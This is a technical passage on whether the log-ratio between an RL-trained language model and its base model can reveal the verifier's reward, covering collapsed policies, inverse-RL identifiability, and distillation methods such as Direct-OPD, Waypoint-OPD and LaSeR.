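When Fang and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-4B-Base, D²-OPD averaged 47.2% on three mathematics benchmarks, 19.6 points more than ordinary distillation and 9.5 more than the best alternative. The limit on distance accounts for only part of the gain. D²-OPD also mixes the teacher's log-ratio with the gap between teacher and student, and it trains with a form of KL divergence that teaches the student tokens it rarely writes. Fang and colleagues find that each of the three parts helps. The result also provides little evidence about verifiers, because the log-ratio between Qwen3-8B and its base model reflects all of the model's training after pretraining.

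### What a collapsed teacher would pass on

In the four-response example, the nearly deterministic teacher writes B 97% of the time and A, C and D 1% each. Doubling its log-ratio, which is ExOPD with λ = 2, gives a target proportional to π²/π0, in which B has probability 0.999. Even a target that always writes B is only 0.03 nats from this teacher, so amplification can add almost nothing.

Direct-OPD could still change a different student substantially. Suppose the student gives D a probability of 0.70 and A, B and C 0.10 each, so that it succeeds 90% of the time, mostly by a route the teacher no longer uses. The table shows how three teachers change this student when α = 1. One is the penalised optimum at β = 0.5. Another was trained along the expected gradient without a penalty, as in the earlier table of shares, until it reached 90% accuracy.

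| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | After doubling its log-ratio | Student's accuracy after transfer | Student's probability of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised optimum | 91.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 0.77 |
| No penalty, stopped at 90% | 90.0% | 98.2% | 97.7% | 0.69 |
| Nearly collapsed | 99.0% | 99.99% | 99.4% | 0.17 |

The second teacher may explain why transfer works without a penalty. Its log-ratios are 0.57 for B, 0.28 for C, 0.06 for D and −1.39 for A. They differ from the verifier's reward, which is the same for all three correct responses. But the expected update never lowers a correct response's logit or raises a wrong one's, so every correct response ends up with a higher log-ratio than every wrong one. JustRL presumably resembles this teacher more than the other two, but a real network shares weights between prompts, so the ordering isn't guaranteed.

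The nearly collapsed teacher gives the student the highest accuracy in the table, but it does so by moving the student from D to B. The student's probability of B rises from 0.10 to 0.81, and most of the student's own correct solutions disappear.

If the student can't write B, the outcome depends on the probabilities that the teacher's training happened to leave on the other responses. For a student that writes D 70% of the time and A 30%, the same nearly collapsed teacher raises accuracy to 90%. If the teacher's training had left D at one in a million instead of one in a hundred, with the difference going to B, the teacher would still be right 99% of the time, but the student's accuracy would fall to 0.1%. Direct-OPD depends on these probabilities because it scores the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position, even those the teacher would never write.

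All three teachers in the table improve the student, so we can't tell from a rise in accuracy which kind of log-ratio produced it. The experiments show that the log-ratios of JustRL and QuestA favour helpful tokens often enough to train on, particularly where reinforcement learning changed the probabilities a lot. These log-ratios give the student a useful direction for training, but that is much less than recovering the verifier's reward, which would give every correct solution the same score.

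## What could still be learned about the verifier from a collapsed policy?

If a policy always writes response B in the four-response example, we can't get a usable reward for A, C or D from its log-ratios. But its choice of B is still evidence about the reward. Results from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer rewards from behaviour, strictly limit what we can learn from one such choice. We can learn more from choices on many prompts, provided we already have some idea of what the verifier might have rewarded.

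### What a single choice rules out

If the policy is optimal, no other response gets a higher reward than B. A 0/1 verifier could score the four responses in 16 ways, nine of which fit this policy. B is correct in eight of the nine, and all four responses are wrong in the other. The eight include every combination of scores for A, C and D, so the choice of B gives no information about whether those three are correct.

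*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity about a reward. Representational ambiguity remains however much optimal behaviour we observe. For example, a constant reward fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it also leaves every decision unchanged. Experimental ambiguity, which includes our uncertainty about C and D, can be reduced by more experiments.

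Knowing the training method makes it easier to rule out a constant reward. Under GRPO, a constant reward would make every advantage zero, so training on this prompt couldn't have changed the policy, though training on other prompts might have. Random rewards are harder to rule out because symmetric clipping can lower entropy even when the rewards contain no information.

Amin and Singh propose experiments in which the same agent acts in several environments. Its actions have different consequences in each, but the reward for reaching a given state stays the same. Each environment adds constraints on the reward, and a learner who can choose them freely needs only a few environments.

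This doesn't carry over easily to a language model. Writing a token always has the same consequence, which is that the text gets one token longer. A new prompt brings new responses with unknown rewards of their own, so by itself it adds no constraint on the old ones. One could ban B and repeat the training with the same verifier to see whether the policy settles on C, but anyone able to do that could have the verifier score C directly.

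### What randomness adds

A policy that keeps some randomness reveals much more, under certain conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study training with an entropy bonus of strength λ, the temperature. They prove that if the optimal policy gives every action a positive probability and λ is known, the rewards consistent with it are exactly those of the form

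reward for a token = λ log π(token | s) + v(s) − γ v(s′).

Here s and s′ are the text before and after the token, γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards, and v can be any function of the text. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward. A single choice among four responses has four unknown rewards but only three independent probabilities, so one constant remains unknown. This constant corresponds to β log Z in the original inversion.

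A reference penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of β log π0. Subtracting that extra reward turns log π in the formula into the log-ratio. Apart from the discount factor, the result is the token-level identity from *From r to Q*.

The theorem requires positive probabilities because the optimum at any positive λ gives every action some probability, so a fully deterministic policy is not optimal for any finite reward. As λ approaches zero, the problem becomes the classical one without an entropy bonus, where very little can be inferred about the reward. In the formula, the first term for an unused token becomes zero times minus infinity.

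Even a small positive λ causes practical problems. With a 0/1 reward and a reference penalty of 0.01, a wrong response should have a log-ratio 100 nats below that of a correct one. Cao and colleagues estimate a policy by counting how often each action occurs, but no one would observe an event with a probability near e⁻¹⁰⁰. We can compute a language model's log-probabilities without sampling, but as we saw, training has little direct control over probabilities this small.

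One can't recover the scale of the reward without the temperature. The inferred reward also depends on the assumed objective. The nearly collapsed policy writes B 97% of the time and A, C and D 1% each. If we assume an entropy bonus, A, C and D have equal rewards, and at λ = 0.22 the policy is exactly optimal for a verifier that accepts only B. If we assume a reference penalty instead, the four responses have four different rewards, which no 0/1 verifier could have given. Both inferred rewards are wrong if the verifier accepts B, C and D and training used neither term.

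Cao and colleagues show that two optimal policies for the same reward, trained with different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. That result also depends on the entropy bonus, so a second collapsed policy wouldn't supply the missing information.

### Choices on many prompts

Suppose an investigator has the base model, the collapsed policy and 100 prompts with known answers. The base model's most frequent answer is correct on 40 prompts, and the collapsed policy's answer is correct on 75. The table shows one way these two sets of correctly answered prompts could overlap.

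| Base model's favourite answer | Collapsed policy's answer | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The same | 38 |
| Correct | A wrong answer | 2 |
| Wrong | The correct answer | 37 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 18 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 5 |

The hypothesis that training rewarded correct answers predicts the policy's answer on 75 prompts, compared with 56 for the hypothesis that training only sharpened the base model towards its most likely answers.

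On the 40 prompts where the base model's favourite answer is correct, a reward for correctness and sharpening alone predict the same answer, so these prompts can't distinguish the two explanations. On the other 60, the policy gave the correct answer 37 times and the base model's wrong favourite 18 times. If the two answers had been equally likely in each of these 55 cases, the policy would have chosen the correct one 37 or more times with a probability of less than 1%. The choices therefore support a reward for correctness over sharpening alone, and we can conclude this without knowing the size of any log-ratio.

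If we assumed the policy was exactly optimal, its 25 wrong answers would rule out the correctness reward too. The investigator therefore has to allow for errors, and it helps to know where to expect them. GRPO can learn from a correct response only if the policy samples one. In a group of 16, the chance of at least one correct response is 97% if the success rate is 20%, but only 1.6% if it is 0.1%. If the verifier rewarded correctness, the 18 prompts where the policy kept a wrong favourite should mostly be ones the base model almost never solves.

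The inference also depends on what we mean by sharpening. Suppose B, C and D share a final answer in the four-response example. Sharpening whole responses then leads to the wrong response, A, while training on majority votes leads to the correct answer. In that case, a policy that writes B is evidence against whole-response sharpening but not against majority-vote sharpening.

Random rewards can also raise accuracy, as in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, so a correct answer that was not among the base model's most probable ones is not necessarily evidence of a verifier.

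### Who supplies the rule?

The argument from 100 prompts works only because "correct" is a single rule that applies to all of them. Without such a rule, the rewards on each prompt are separate unknowns. Cao and colleagues note that one can always explain a deterministic choice by giving the chosen action any positive reward and everything else zero. Doing this for every prompt gives the rule "reward whatever the policy wrote", which fits all 100 choices, including the 25 mistakes. But unlike the correctness rule, it can't be used to predict what the policy will write on the next prompt.

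The investigator therefore has to propose the candidate rules, and two sensible ones may fit the policy equally well. For example, the verifier in *LaSeR* gave a reward of 1 only if both the answer and its format were correct. If a collapsed policy always uses the required format, its correct answers fit a reward for correctness alone just as well. A verifier also compares answers with an answer key, so a rule that rewards true answers differs from one that rewards matching the key only where the key is wrong. Adding more prompts does not help distinguish two rules if both select the same response on every added prompt.

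A few prompts on which two candidate rules disagree could be enough to tell which one the verifier rewards. Suppose the policy follows the true rule on 75% of such prompts and the rival rule on 10%. Each prompt then multiplies the odds in favour of the true rule by about 3.7 on average (a geometric mean), so three prompts take the odds from even to about 50 to 1. These must be different prompts, because a collapsed policy repeats its answer when the same prompt is sampled again. The hard part is thinking of the rival rule, without which one doesn't know which prompts to look for.

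### Using an earlier checkpoint

The size of the log-ratio might become informative again if we could reduce the part that comes from base surprisal. We could try using a checkpoint saved before the policy collapsed. The table shows the log-ratios in the four-response example when training follows the expected gradient without a penalty.

| Accuracy | A (wrong) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
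| 90% | −1.39 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 99% | −3.69 | 0.90 | −0.04 | −0.51 |
| 99.9% | −5.99 | 1.08 | −0.78 | −1.40 |

At 90% accuracy, all three correct responses have positive log-ratios within 0.51 nats of each other. By 99.9%, the range has grown to 2.48 nats, and the log-ratios of C and D have turned negative. The log-ratios at the earlier checkpoint are thus closer to a reward that treats correct responses equally, although the later checkpoint is more accurate.

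The closest published method uses an intermediate checkpoint differently. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Waypoint-OPD*, build on Direct-OPD, which trains a student on a teacher's log-ratio. They trained two Qwen3-4B teachers with GRPO for 1,200 steps each, one on mathematics and one on code, and kept the checkpoints from step 600. At each position in the student's output, they compute how the teacher's log-probabilities for the student's 16 most likely tokens changed in each half of training. They subtract each half's average change, weighted by the student's probabilities, and then measure the cosine similarity between the two sets of changes.

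If the similarity is 1, both halves moved the teacher's preferences in the same direction, and the student learns from the full log-ratio between the first and last checkpoints. If the similarity is 0.5, the log-ratio counts half as much, and if it is zero or negative, the log-ratio doesn't count. A further adjustment keeps the average weight in each batch near 0.8. The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks and five code evaluations.

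| Student | Mathematics, Direct-OPD | Mathematics, Waypoint-OPD | Code, Direct-OPD | Code, Waypoint-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.96% | 56.14% | 50.59% | 53.25% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.61% | 59.20% | 56.30% | 57.82% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55.96% | 57.85% | 56.35% | 57.54% |

Assigning the weights to the right positions seems to matter. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, removing the weights lowered the average to 53.50%, and shuffling them between positions lowered it to 51.20%. Steps 500, 600 and 700 all gave between 56.13% and 56.18%, so the exact checkpoint mattered little.

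These weights can discard changes that training later reversed, some of which were probably drift. They can't remove a preference that kept growing in the same direction, as the favourite's lead over other correct responses does. In the example, suppose the 90% policy is the intermediate checkpoint and the 99.9% policy is the final one. For a student that puts a third of its probability on each of B, C and D, the similarity is 0.97. The method would therefore keep almost all of the teacher's preference for B, even though C and D are just as correct.

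Hou and colleagues trained both teachers without a reference penalty but don't report their entropy, so we don't know whether either had collapsed. They didn't choose step 600 for its entropy. By then, the mathematics teacher's accuracy had risen from 24.8% to 51.8%, and it reached 56.1% at the end, so most of the improvement came in the first half of training. The experiments support using the history of a teacher's training, but we can't conclude from them whether the early log-ratio estimates the verifier's reward better than the final one.

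### Reading a token that nobody writes

For text written by a collapsed policy, the policy's own log-probability is nearly constant, so differences in the log-ratio come from the base model. In *LaSeR*, Yang and colleagues make the base model's term constant instead, by looking at the probability that one unused special token comes right after the solution. Qwen2.5-7B-Base gives this token a log-probability of about −23 whatever the problem or solution, so any variation in the token's log-ratio must come from the trained policy.

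The variation doesn't become a reward by itself. Yang and colleagues add a term to the training loss,

( β × (log-ratio of the special token) − verifier's reward )²,

with β = 0.1. To make this zero, the log-ratio must be 10 after a correct solution and 0 after a wrong one. The token's log-probability is then about −13 or −23, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million or one in ten billion. A score above 0.5 counts as a judgement that the solution is correct.

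This also solves the problem of comparing different prompts. Yang and colleagues derive the score by treating verification as a separate task with its own reference penalty. Because the base model almost never writes the special token, Z for that task is within a few millionths of 1, and log Z is practically zero everywhere. The scores therefore need no unknown constant for each prompt. The base model's exact log-probabilities turned out to be unnecessary as well. In one comparison, replacing them with the constant −23 gave an average F1 score of 79.4%, against 79.3% with the exact values. (F1 here is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on correct solutions and the accuracy on wrong ones.)

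The trained scores predicted well whether the model's own mathematical solutions were correct. For Qwen2.5-7B, F1 averaged 79.6% over five benchmarks, about the same as the 80.0% from a separate 72-billion-parameter reward model. A model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 49.2%, but it judged its solutions through a written prompt instead of the special token, so we can't infer how much the token reveals without the extra training. On general reasoning questions, where the verifier was itself a small language model, F1 during training was only 65% to 70%.

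Yang and colleagues found a length bias in the ordinary log-ratio using 32 solutions by Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B to one AIME 2024 problem. The running total tended to rise whether the solution was correct or wrong. Accumulating base surprisal would produce this pattern, but so would any difference between the two models, because the expected log-ratio at each position of a policy's own writing is a KL divergence, which is never negative. The pattern therefore isn't evidence that this policy had collapsed.

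The main experiments used no reference penalty in the GRPO objective, and the paper doesn't report the policy's entropy. In principle, the special token could work even in a nearly deterministic policy. A token with a probability of two in a million adds only about 0.00003 nats of entropy, and the ten-nat gap between correct and wrong solutions is much larger than the rounding errors discussed earlier. Pushing the token's probability to 1 after correct solutions, as ordinary fine-tuning would, markedly reduced the rewards during training.

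But someone who receives an ordinary collapsed policy can't use this method to find out what its verifier rewarded. Nothing in standard training connects the special token to correctness, so its probability is another leftover. Adding the connection requires the verifier's judgements, which the investigator doesn't have. A developer can use the method to record the reward in the model, but this takes additional training.

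### Weighting by probability

Weighting each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, as Christian and colleagues do, doesn't remove base surprisal. In a fully collapsed policy, the chosen token has π = 1, so its score becomes

½ (1 + π0) × (−log π0).

This is the base surprisal multiplied by a number between one half and one. It always rises as π0 falls, so the weighted score ranks chosen tokens in the same order as base surprisal does. A policy that always writes B scores 0.78 for B, and one that always writes D scores 1.27 for D, although both responses are correct.

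Weighting by the trained policy's probability alone suppresses the leftovers more. For the nearly collapsed policy, B scores 1.14, and A, C and D all score within 0.04 of zero. If C's probability fell from 0.01 to one in a million, its score would change by only 0.03, whereas its raw log-ratio would change by 9.2 nats. But the weighting only removes the unreliable numbers. It adds no information about the verifier, and A now looks the same as C and D.

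Christian and colleagues ran an easier test. Their fine-tuned Gemma model answered questions about the greatest thing in the world with one of the ten authority words, such as "duty", and they compared eight scores. When the chat format matched the one used in training, four of the scores put all ten words in their top ten. These included the mixture-weighted score, the score weighted by the trained model alone, and one that raised every log-probability below −10 to −10. When the format didn't match, the two weighted scores did equally well. They preferred the mixture-weighted score because swapping the two models only reverses its signs.

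The training set had 36 prompts and 360 pairs, so it appears to have paired every prompt with all ten words. A model that fits such data well should keep all ten likely. If the model had instead learned from a verifier that accepted any of the ten and had collapsed onto "duty", the other nine would have lost probability, and no weighting could have identified them as correct. The test shows that a weighted log-ratio can find words that fine-tuning made common, but it did not involve a verifier or a policy that had collapsed onto one of several correct responses.

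### A control run without a verifier

One could also train a second copy of the base model on the same prompts with the same settings, but without the verifier. Subtracting the second model's log-ratio from the first model's gives

(log π₁ − log π0) − (log π₂ − log π0) = log π₁ − log π₂,

where π₁ had the verifier and π₂ did not. The base model cancels. Changes that both runs share, such as a preference for the base model's usual phrasing, largely cancel too.

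If the control has also collapsed, however, the difference in log-probability between the two models reflects the control's leftover probabilities instead of the base surprisal. Suppose the verifier's run always writes B, while the control has sharpened towards A and left B at 0.01. The difference for B is then 4.6 nats. If the control had left B at one in a million, the difference would be 13.8 nats, with almost no change in what either model writes. Comparing which answers the two models choose is safer. In the example with 100 prompts, the control's answers would replace the base model's favourites. If the control got 50 right instead of 40, the gain to be explained by the verifier would be 25 answers, not 35.

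The choice of control affects the result. He et al. divide the rewards that a model can generate for itself into those based on confidence and those based on agreement among several responses. One confidence reward is the probability of the whole response, which shrinks with every extra token and so tends to favour short responses, while another is the average log-probability per token, which has no built-in preference for length. Majority voting on final answers is the closest match to a verifier, because it also gives 0 or 1 for the answer and differs only in which answer it treats as correct.

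He et al. report that training on majority votes can improve reasoning even when the votes are incorrect, so gains in a majority-vote control may not come from choosing the right label. Someone who compared the verifier-trained policy only with the untrained base model would wrongly credit the verifier with such gains. A run with random rewards could be another control, since it would include the entropy loss from clipping.

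Timing is also a problem because performance under self-generated rewards eventually falls. He et al. find that when this happens depends more on the base model than on engineering choices. After the same number of steps, the control may therefore be failing while the run with a verifier is still improving. Comparing checkpoints with similar entropy would be fairer, though two policies with the same average entropy can be uncertain about different prompts.

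He et al. studied how far training without labels can scale, not how much a verifier contributes to a log-ratio. Their self-rewarded runs have no verifier whose reward could be recovered. *When Self-Belief Misleads* is closer to the design needed here because it compares true labels with majority votes, although it does so to explain why performance falls. Even with a well-matched control, the two kinds of training would favor the same answers wherever the majority is correct, so the evidence about the verifier would come from prompts where the majority is wrong.
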